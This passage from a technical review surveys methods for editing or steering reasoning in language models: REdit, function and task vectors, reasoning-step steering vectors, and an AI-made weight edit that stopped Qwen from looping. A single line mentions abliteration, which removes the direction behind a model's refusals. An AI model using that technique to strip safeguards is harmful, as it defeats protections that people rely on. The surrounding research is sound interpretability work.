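The fourth ingredient resembles AlphaEdit's protection of stored facts, but it removes only half of the update's component along the protected direction. If the proposed update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update becomes (1.5, 4). Lei and colleagues describe the protected direction as the gradient of the model's error on the pattern at hand, but their pseudocode uses the gradient of the training objective, which is also the update. Removing half of an update along its own direction halves the step, so a run that followed the pseudocode would have had a lower learning rate and no real projection.

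Reshaping the model takes 200 rounds of about a minute each on four A100 graphics processors. The edit itself then takes ten steps of LoRA on a single question. Because the edit requires more than three hours of retraining first, REdit as a whole is much less surgical than ROME or a steering vector. The retraining is easier to justify if many edits follow, since they can all start from the same reshaped model.

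### What the reshaping bought

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B. Locality here must mean the share of previously correct answers that stay correct after an edit, because the unedited model was right only 60.7% of the time at level 1.

| Level | Measure | Unedited | LoRA | ROME | AlphaEdit | REdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generality | 60.7 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
| | Locality | – | 84.9 | 89.8 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
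| 2 | Generality | 53.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| | Locality | – | 91.5 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| 3 | Generality | 45.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| | Locality | – | 92.3 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 |

At level 1, REdit is clearly ahead on both measures. At level 3, it leads AlphaEdit on generality by 0.8 points, less than the reported uncertainty of 1.6, and ROME matches it on locality. ROME's locality score deserves somewhat less weight because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality, and ROME changed the answer to the edited question itself much less often than the other methods did.

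The comparison with LoRA alone is the most informative, since REdit uses the same LoRA edit after reshaping. The 10-point difference in generality at level 1 therefore comes from the reshaping, but it is less clear that separating the circuits caused it. Reshaping raised accuracy modestly before any edit, most of all at level 1. The importance scores also depend on the right answers, so the reshaped model has had indirect training on many labelled questions, while the other editors used only one. The comparison lacks a control model that gets the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with the same protections, before the LoRA edit.

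Ordinary fine-tuning could be hard to beat. In 2024, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,280 ContextHub questions, about five per template, and it became nearly perfect on real-world questions at the two easiest levels. GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than Qwen2.5-3B, and the fine-tuning was meant to improve every pattern at once. Still, fine-tuning is simpler than REdit for someone who only wants a model to reason better on these templates. REdit's advantage would have to be that it changes one pattern without disturbing the rest.

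Lei and colleagues also removed REdit's components one at a time. At level 1, removing meta-learning or either protection lowered generality by at most 1.2 points but locality by 3.6 to 4.8 points. At level 3, removing the weight protection lowered generality from 55.0% to 50.9%, about the same as plain LoRA. This drop is consistent with a real projection, but also with the simpler reading of the pseudocode, in which removing the protection doubles the step size.

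In another test, the researchers reshaped the model using 20% to 80% of the patterns and edited the rest. Results declined slightly with fewer patterns but stayed better than without reshaping. This is encouraging, although 20% of six patterns is only one or two. REdit also had the highest generality when they repeated the main comparison on Gemma 3 1B. At level 1 it reached 70.8%, against 69.4% for AlphaEdit and 47.1% before editing, but locality was only 80.6%, so each edit lost about a fifth of the previously correct answers.

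### Learning the rule or recognising the template

Whether premises prove a goal depends only on their form, so all 60 questions from a ContextHub template have the same answer. A model could therefore get full marks for generality by recognising the template and giving the answer it learned, without making the inference.

Two other datasets are better in this respect. TemplateGSM contains arithmetic word problems, such as one where someone sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the answer changes with the numbers. On 600 of these problems, every method did worse than on logic, but REdit was still the best. On questions about dates, such as what day follows Christmas Eve in a given year, REdit raised accuracy from 41.5% to 57.6%, compared with 50.8% for AlphaEdit. Memorising one answer would not easily explain these gains. But the wording of these templates barely changes, so the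 model may have learned how to respond to a familiar sentence. A convincing test would vary both the wording and the answer, whereas ContextHub varies only the wording and TemplateGSM varies mainly the answer.

Longer inferences would also help. ContextHub's harder questions chain several steps together, as in this one:

- If C or D is true, then E is true.
- If A is false, then B is true.
- If B or E is true, then F is true.
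- F is false. Is A true?

Since F is false, B must be false, and so A must be true. Both steps use modus tollens, so if an edit had changed how a model handles modus tollens, this answer should also change. Lei and colleagues edited and tested chained questions, but they treated each chain as a separate pattern. They did not report whether an edit to a one-step rule carried over to chains that use it. Under their definitions, such a change would count as interference, because a chain that contains modus tollens comes from a different template. The model also had to reply with a single word, so these experiments don't show whether an edit still holds when a model reasons in writing.

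The fixed set of answers, "True", "False" and "N/A", creates another risk. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. When the number was above 5, copying a single middle-layer vector from a prompt with a number of 5 or less changed the answer from "dog" to "cat" almost every time. They then copied the vector from a prompt where the number was still above 5 but the two words in the rule were swapped. The patched model still answered "dog", although the answer to the other prompt was "cat". So the vector carried whether the condition was true, not which word to output.

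The step from the condition to the word generalized much less well. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small set of directions that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly on new questions but had almost no effect on another pair of words. Without that second test, they would have thought they had found a general mechanism for choosing the answer. Lei and colleagues' edits might also depend on their answer words, and asking for "yes", "no" or "can't tell" would be an easy way to check.

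### Do models have abstract rules to edit?

The best evidence that a rule can exist apart from particular words comes from simpler patterns. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed an ABA pattern (such as "cup tree cup") or an ABB pattern. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

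Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. Early heads mark each word as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it matches. Middle heads predict whether an A or a B comes next, and late heads retrieve the word that has that role. To separate roles from words, they compared "cup tree cup" with "tree cup cup". The final "cup" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the early or middle heads' outputs between such prompts pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Disabling the most important heads soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling unimportant heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

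In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used this to test whether a model has learned a rule. They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They then averaged the activations at the third word separately for ABA and ABB examples, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations in every layer. If the model represents the rule abstractly, it should now complete ABA examples as if they were ABB.

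In models trained on varied data, the swap worked nearly every time. But when each word always played the same role in training, it almost never worked, even though the models' accuracy on familiar questions was close to perfect. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap worked 5% of the time in models trained on two patterns and 95% of the time in models trained on ten. High accuracy on a template is therefore weak evidence of an abstract rule, and the same concern applies to REdit's generality scores. A failed swap doesn't prove that the model has no rule, since the model might represent it somewhere else. A successful swap switches the model between two patterns it already knows, without teaching it a new one.

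Even in Llama 3 70B, the roles were not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain content effects, where a model's judgement of an argument depends on its subject matter. For instance, a model may accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes a steering vector equal to the model's average activation when it judges validity minus its average when it judges plausibility. Simply adding this vector did not remove the bias, but intervening at a layer chosen for each model reduced it, in many cases to near zero and with better accuracy. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports similar success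 on syllogisms.

These interventions remove interference with the logical rule and leave the rule itself unchanged. The aneurysm error might call for the same treatment. If the model infers "no aneurysm" from "no bleeding" only because that inference is usually correct in medicine, its rule is fine and its medical knowledge is interfering. Researchers can check this with ContextHub, which also states each template in meaningless letters. If the model answers the letter version correctly but the medical version wrongly, it doesn't need a new rule.

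## Can a whole procedure be switched on or off with one vector?

A model that already has the right rule may only need a trigger to use it, such as examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty" without being told to give opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In October 2023, two groups found that a single vector could have much of the same effect as such examples. When they inserted the vector into a model as it processed only "clean →", the model often still gave the opposite.

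### From examples to a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts whose examples show the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that they no longer show a task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
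3. Keep the heads with the largest rise across all tasks. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
4. Add up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the *function vector* for that task.

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation, GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the questions that each model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'daily' means", GPT-J normally wrote "every day", but with the translation vector it wrote "tous les jours".

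Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced an activation instead of adding to it. They gave the model examples such as "apple → red, lime → green", followed by an irrelevant query, "plum →". They copied the residual vector at the last arrow from a middle layer and pasted it into the same place while the model read only "corn →". Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

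Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. The examples in the prompt showed the model how to give the next letter of the alphabet, while the pasted vector came from a letter-capitalising task. The model capitalised 77% of the time, so the vector can override examples that are still available to the model.

### How far a vector carries

Function vectors depend on the form of the examples used to make them more than the first results suggested. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made three vectors for "give the opposite", using English examples, French examples and English multiple-choice questions. They added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed "salty" in a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector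 raised the probability of "su" and "dou", presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format start with a bracket.

These vectors evidently mix the procedure with how the answer is written. Opiełka and colleagues also built *concept vectors*, from heads that respond similarly to the same concept in every format. All three versions of the concept vector for opposites raised "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. But concept vectors generally had weaker effects, and almost none when the prompt had no examples. In all four models they tested, the two kinds of vector shared none of their five best heads. The heads that respond most consistently to a procedure may therefore not be the ones that make the model carry it out.

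A second limit concerns rules with a condition. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a pasted vector acts like one example blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer, a single example can only produce a rank-one map, $W = uv^T$. Suppose such a map sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Everything it produces is a multiple of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the map twice gives $c^2x = x$, so $y$ must be $x$ or $-x$.

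The theory therefore predicts that one vector will fail on most tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. The table shows Llama 7B's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, both ways | Ten examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the case of a letter | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Translate English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
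| Change present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Change singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Give the opposite | – | – | 73 | 83 |

The result for changing case is the clearest because the model succeeded every time when given the examples. With the vector, it gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. The results for translation and tense are less informative because the model also did badly with the examples. The results for opposites fit the theory fairly well if the model represents "hot" and "cold" by roughly opposite vectors.

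This matters for rule editing because many rules depend on a condition. To swap the case of letters, a model has to treat uppercase and lowercase letters differently, and to multiply before adding, it has to distinguish between the operators. A vector that reliably makes a model capitalise letters is therefore weak evidence that another vector could change the order of operations.

Putting examples in the prompt can also give higher accuracy than using a vector. Averaged over a range of tasks in Llama 13B, a vector raised accuracy from 10.3% to 72.3%, while two examples in the prompt gave 72.9% and four gave 81.5%.

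### Does the vector contain the procedure?

The vector for opposites is the same whether the next word is "hot" or "big", so later layers have to produce "cold" for one and "small" for the other. Todd and colleagues therefore describe a function vector as triggering a procedure instead of performing it. They found that the vector largely stopped working when they added it in late layers, as expected if it depends on the layers that follow.

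A simpler possibility is that the vector just makes a certain kind of answer more likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 output words as the originals. For opposites, the substitute scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, it scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2%. Favouring the names of capital cities is apparently enough to get many answers right when the prompt already names a country, but opposites need something more specific.

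Some vectors can also be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same method worked only 7% of the time when the task was to give the opposite of the last word, so it isn't reliable for every task.

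The most direct test uses the circuit that Yang and colleagues found for ABA and ABB patterns. In this circuit, middle heads predict the next role and late heads retrieve the word in that role. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B only the first two words of a pattern, so the prompt didn't indicate which rule to follow. A function vector for each rule supplied that information. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the intended rule.

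| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector | 86 | 89 |
| Function vector, middle heads off | 65 | 89 |
| Function vector, late heads off | 13 | 29 |

The vector could replace most of the middle heads' function but depended heavily on the late heads. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at about 0.5%. Wessel concludes that the vector feeds a circuit already in the weights.

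This is good evidence that the model uses existing machinery, but the rule is so simple that it is hard to separate that machinery from what the vector supplies. The late heads fetch a word, which many tasks require. The vector determined whether the model repeated the first word or the second, which is most of the difference between ABA and ABB. In translation, by contrast, the second language's vocabulary has to come from the weights.

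An edit can also call a procedure without using the model's normal way of calling it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first made an edit whose effect they could predict exactly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed part of the state inside the model without changing the written text. If the model used this internal value, it would apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they also changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match.

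They then tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They also measured how much the activation at the edited layer changes naturally when correct examples replace shuffled ones in the prompt. The function vectors were 77 times as large as this change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at that layer alone with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of making the same replacement there and in every later layer. The full-size function vectors had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

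In these two cases, the vector worked without recreating the state the model normally enters during the task. In Qwen, several other structured directions of the same size also worked, which makes it doubtful that the function vector specifically represented the past tense. These findings seem to conflict with those of Hendel and colleagues, who pasted in a single natural activation and kept most of the accuracy. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where pasting worked best, while Shih and colleagues chose layers where adding an enlarged vector worked well.

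A vector can also give a model a specific fact. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, trained a system that turns a statement such as "plays the oboe" into a vector. Adding that vector to the model's vector for "John" makes the model more likely to complete "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". The added vector supplies the fact that John plays the oboe, and the model infers where he works from what it already knows about oboists.

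### Switching reasoning steps on

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, and often check their work or *backtrack*, abandoning one approach for another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the steps by kind in 500 chains from models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. They made a steering vector for each kind of step. On 50 new problems, adding the matching vector made the models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. They did not measure whether the answers improved.

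The models may have had some of this machinery before they learned to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector taken from a *base model*, one without reasoning training, that makes the reasoning-trained version of that model backtrack. The vector does more than make words associated with backtracking more likely.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much reasoning they could get from a base model by steering it. Their hybrid system runs the base model and a reasoning model side by side. When the two agree on the next token, the system outputs it. When they disagree, a sparse autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's current activation as one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and the system steers the base model with the matching vector.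 The table shows accuracy, in percent, for one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, paired with two different reasoning models.

| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, while R1-Distill learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Across four pairs of each kind, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation can teach it new ones.

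The controls support part of this. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20–28% of the gap, and random directions made the base model worse. But the hybrid depends heavily on the second model, which determines where to steer and which vector to use. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce that model's next token. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could reflect poor vectors instead of new reasoning steps. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but a fixed set of vectors would not determine when to use them without the second model.

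Sometimes there is an obvious point at which to intervene. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies the moments when a model proposes an answer and either stops or continues. Three 32-billion-parameter models proposed answers about eight times per response, but about 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal and used the high and low ratings to make a steering vector for confidence.

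Adding this confidence direction partway through a response shortened it by about 1,300 tokens, with four fewer proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the response by about 2,500 tokens, with almost five more proposals. Accuracy changed little, probably because most of the extra checks only confirmed the same answer. Shortening the response could reduce accuracy more on problems where checking often finds a mistake.

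The confidence direction changes an input to the decision about whether to check, much as some grammar edits changed the subject's number but not the agreement rule. Cheng and colleagues also built a direction from the difference between stopping and continuing. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but affected the model's confidence ratings much less. Two vectors can therefore switch the same behaviour on or off while changing different things inside the model.

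### From a prompt to a weight change

A prompt's effect can also become a lasting change to the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* starts from an exact result that some of the same researchers had proved earlier. Suppose that, at one token, a layer's attention part outputs $a$ without an instruction and $a + \delta$ with it. The first matrix of the MLP, $W$, then receives $a + \delta$. Changing $W$ produces the same result without the instruction:

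$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}, \qquad (W + \Delta)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta).$$

The residual stream carries $\delta$ past the MLP, so the method also adds $\delta$ to the layer's output. Together, the two changes exactly reproduce the instruction's effect on that token.

The difficulty is that every token has its own $a$ and $\delta$, whereas a stored edit has to work for all of them. The constant vector with the smallest squared error is the average of the $\delta$s. This gives a theoretical reason for making steering vectors from averages, as researchers usually do. The corresponding matrix is

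$$\Delta = \left(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^T\right)\left(\sum_i a_i a_i^T\right)^{-1}.$$

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix. Suppose one token has $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$, and another has $a = (0, 1)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for both tokens. The matrix is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives each token the right change. With many tokens, the matrix is usually only approximate too.

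The formula closely resembles MEMIT's but lacks the term that protects ordinary text. The full method adds a penalty on large changes, but the penalty is the same in every direction, so it gives no extra protection to the directions the model uses most.

In Gemma 3 1B, ten examples were enough to make a patch for multiplying. With this patch, the model turned "3, 4, 7" into 84 without an instruction, and a different patch made it give the sum, 14. Both patches scored 100% on their tests. The patch for translating French into English scored 92.7%, compared with 97.4% for an instruction in the prompt. On capital cities, the patch scored 47.6% and the instruction 79.0%.

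Ten examples are too few to teach multiplication, so that patch almost certainly uses an ability the model already had. But a weight change can also store new content. With patches for invented dictionaries of 32 entries, the model answered correctly 91% of the time, although accuracy fell considerably when the question was reworded. The new associations therefore depended on a particular wording. The theory gives no reason to expect more than this from a patch, because a patch is meant to reproduce whatever the prompt would have made the model do.

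### Subtracting a task from the weights

The original *task vector*, from which Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name, is a change to the whole network. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\tau.$$

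If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.3 to 0.5, its entry in $\tau$ is 0.2. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, while setting it to −1 moves the original weight down to 0.1. Adding the vectors of several tasks can combine their skills. A model with two added task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and one with eight kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a task's vector is meant to make a model forget that task. In tests on eight image-recognition tasks, from satellite photographs to traffic signs, subtracting the vector for a task lowered average accuracy on it from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size caused the same loss on ImageNet but left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the large drop was specific to the chosen task.

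Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic. These tests measure what the model writes by default, so they don't establish whether it lost the ability to write toxic text or just became less likely to do so.

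Side effects may be larger when tasks are closely related. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for most tasks were nearly at right angles, but those for tasks involving digits overlapped more. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtraction can remove one task in a simplified setting where the other tasks are unrelated to it or contradict it. The order of operations is closely related to addition and multiplication, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even a clean subtraction would only make the model worse at multiplying before adding. Getting the model to calculate from left to right would require a vector from a model that had learned to calculate that way.

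## Can a small weight edit repair a faulty reasoning procedure?

Subtracting a task vector changes weights throughout a model, and the steered base models needed a second model running beside them. A repair confined to a few weights would be more practical. *ThinkEdit* (2025) attempts one for reasoning models that sometimes answer after too little reasoning. According to *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026), the method finds a direction in the activations that tracks reasoning length, then edits the output matrices of about 4% of the attention heads, changing 0.2% of the model's parameters. The edit makes the model reason for longer. Any better answers probably come from steps the model could already take but often skipped.

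Other models have the opposite fault and can't stop reasoning. Qwen3.5-0.8B has a *thinking mode*, in which it reasons at length before answering and tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Its developers warn of this and leave the mode off by default, as Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out.

### Breaking the loops

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at mathematics without any gradient training. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and was allowed up to 50 *forward passes*, each running the model on a whole batch of practice problems or texts. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*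 (Franzen, 2026) reports that the work took 158 turns and 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage.

Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. The table gives percentages, measured with thinking mode on and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Measure | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
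| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Astra also made edits with smaller budgets. With 10 forward passes, the MATH-500 score reached only 12.3%, and 87.2% of answers still hit the limit. With 25 passes, the figures were 14.1% and 86.4%. The score rose sharply only when the loops stopped. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that each budget had only one run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Results also didn't improve steadily with budget, since the 25-pass edit scored lower on IFEval (39.9%) than the 10-pass edit (49.0%).

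### The algebra of the repair

Barry reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair followed the same line of thought, but one made progress and the other kept repeating itself. Astra then computed the usual difference of averages at one layer, subtracting the model's average residual vector for the productive texts from its average for the looping texts. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the *loop direction*, $u$.

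The next step was to find which weights write along $u$. An MLP's output matrix $W$ has one column $w_j$ for each of its 3,584 internal neurons. If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the MLP adds

$$Wh = \sum_j h_j w_j$$

to the residual stream. The number $u \cdot w_j$ is how far column $j$ pushes along the loop direction for each unit of activation. Astra replaced each chosen column with

$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

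Let $a = u \cdot w_j$ be the original push. Since $u$ has length 1, the new push is $a - \alpha a = (1 - \alpha)a$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the push. Astra used $\alpha = 6$, which turns $+a$ into $-5a$, so a neuron that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away from looping five times as hard.

For example, if $u = (1, 0)$ and $w_j = (2, 1)$, the edited column is $(-10, 1)$. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron now adds (−5, 0.5) to the residual stream instead of (1, 0.5). The edit changes only the component along $u$.

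Every column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the whole change to a layer is a rank-one edit. Let $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for the chosen columns and 0 for the rest. Then

$$\Delta W = u v^T, \qquad (W + \Delta W)h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u.$$

The last term is equivalent to steering the activations along $u$ with strength $v \cdot h$. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token, but this strength depends on which neurons are active. ROME's edits have the same algebraic form, but in ROME $v$ responds to one subject, such as the Space Needle, whereas here it responds to how strongly the chosen neurons are already pushing the model towards a loop.

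Astra found the strength and the columns by trial and error on practice problems. In the table, "every column" means every column in the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19.

| Edit | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Random direction | 12.5 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48 |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55 |

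The random direction did little, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on $u$ and doesn't come from just any disturbance. Smaller differences may partly be noise, because each test used a fresh batch of problems. The final edit used the 64 columns in each of the two layers that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit involved 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

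The edit is only moderately selective. Syed measured how much the 64 neurons write along $u$ in looping text and in reasoning that finished. The figures were 0.098 and 0.063 in layer 15, and 0.129 and 0.091 in layer 19. The edit therefore also affects ordinary reasoning, about two-thirds as strongly as it affects loops.

### New ability or a removed obstacle?

Takehi and colleagues write that fixing the loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". The control on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, supports this claim. That model's MATH-500 score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain that Astra reported as "not established".

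A GitHub user ran the unedited Qwen model with thinking mode off, at the same token limit as the edited model, and it scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers. The edited model's 48.1% falls inside that range. Novaknown reports this result and the reply from the edit's developers that turning thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights. The edit did repair thinking mode, but "six times better at maths" compares the repaired mode with a broken one that users can simply switch off. With an 8,000-token limit, the score without thinking fell to 30.0%, so the comparison also depends on the token limit.

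The edit may slightly worsen performance where the model had no fault to repair. Novaknown describes a replication by Jonathan Coletti in which the edited model, with thinking off, scored 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the unedited one. The margin of error for that drop only just excludes zero. The edited model also scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval.

Syed has the most direct evidence that the model was already able to finish its reasoning. He repaired the loops with a different edit, described below, and fed the reasoning that the edited model completed to the unedited model. At the point where the edited model had stopped, the unedited model gave stopping a probability above one half in 94% of cases. The unedited model's rule for when to stop seems intact, but in thinking mode the model rarely reaches a point where the rule applies.

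### Is it weight editing or steering?

Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego argue that Astra's edit is activation steering. Adding $(v \cdot h)u$ during a run does have exactly the same effect as adding $uv^T$ to the weights. They call this context-dependent steering, because the direction is fixed but the strength varies with the input. Astra's $v$ comes from the old weights, through $u \cdot w_j$, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best detector of loops. The edit worked better when Wang and colleagues trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength instead.

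In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) makes the related complaint that a competent human researcher would have done what Astra did. He compares the edit to *abliteration*, an established technique that removes a direction from a model's weights, usually the one behind its refusals.

Barry replaced most of Astra's search with standard mathematics. Astra found $u$ in about 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing $v$. A good $v$ should push hard on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. The push at a token is $v \cdot h$, which is linear in $v$, so this is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers have solved routinely for decades:

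$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} v \cdot h \le -\delta & \text{for looping tokens,} \\ |v \cdot h| \le \varepsilon & \text{for productive tokens.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed elsewhere. Suppose there are two neurons, whose activations are (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, with $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is $v = (-0.5, 0)$. It pushes the looping token by −1 and leaves the productive one and the second neuron's column unchanged. Minimising this sum tends to produce zeros, so the program determines which columns to edit as well as how strongly. With thousands of real tokens, no $v$ meets every condition, so the program adds a penalty for each violation.

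Barry kept eight columns per layer and tested two versions. One used Astra's direction. For the other, a simple repetition detector labelled the model's own reasoning as looping or productive, and the direction was the difference between the two groups' averages. The scores are percentages.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
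| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

A couple of solutions took about a minute each and matched the eight-hour search while changing an eighth as many weights. The program still depended on Astra's choice of layers, so it replaces only part of the work.

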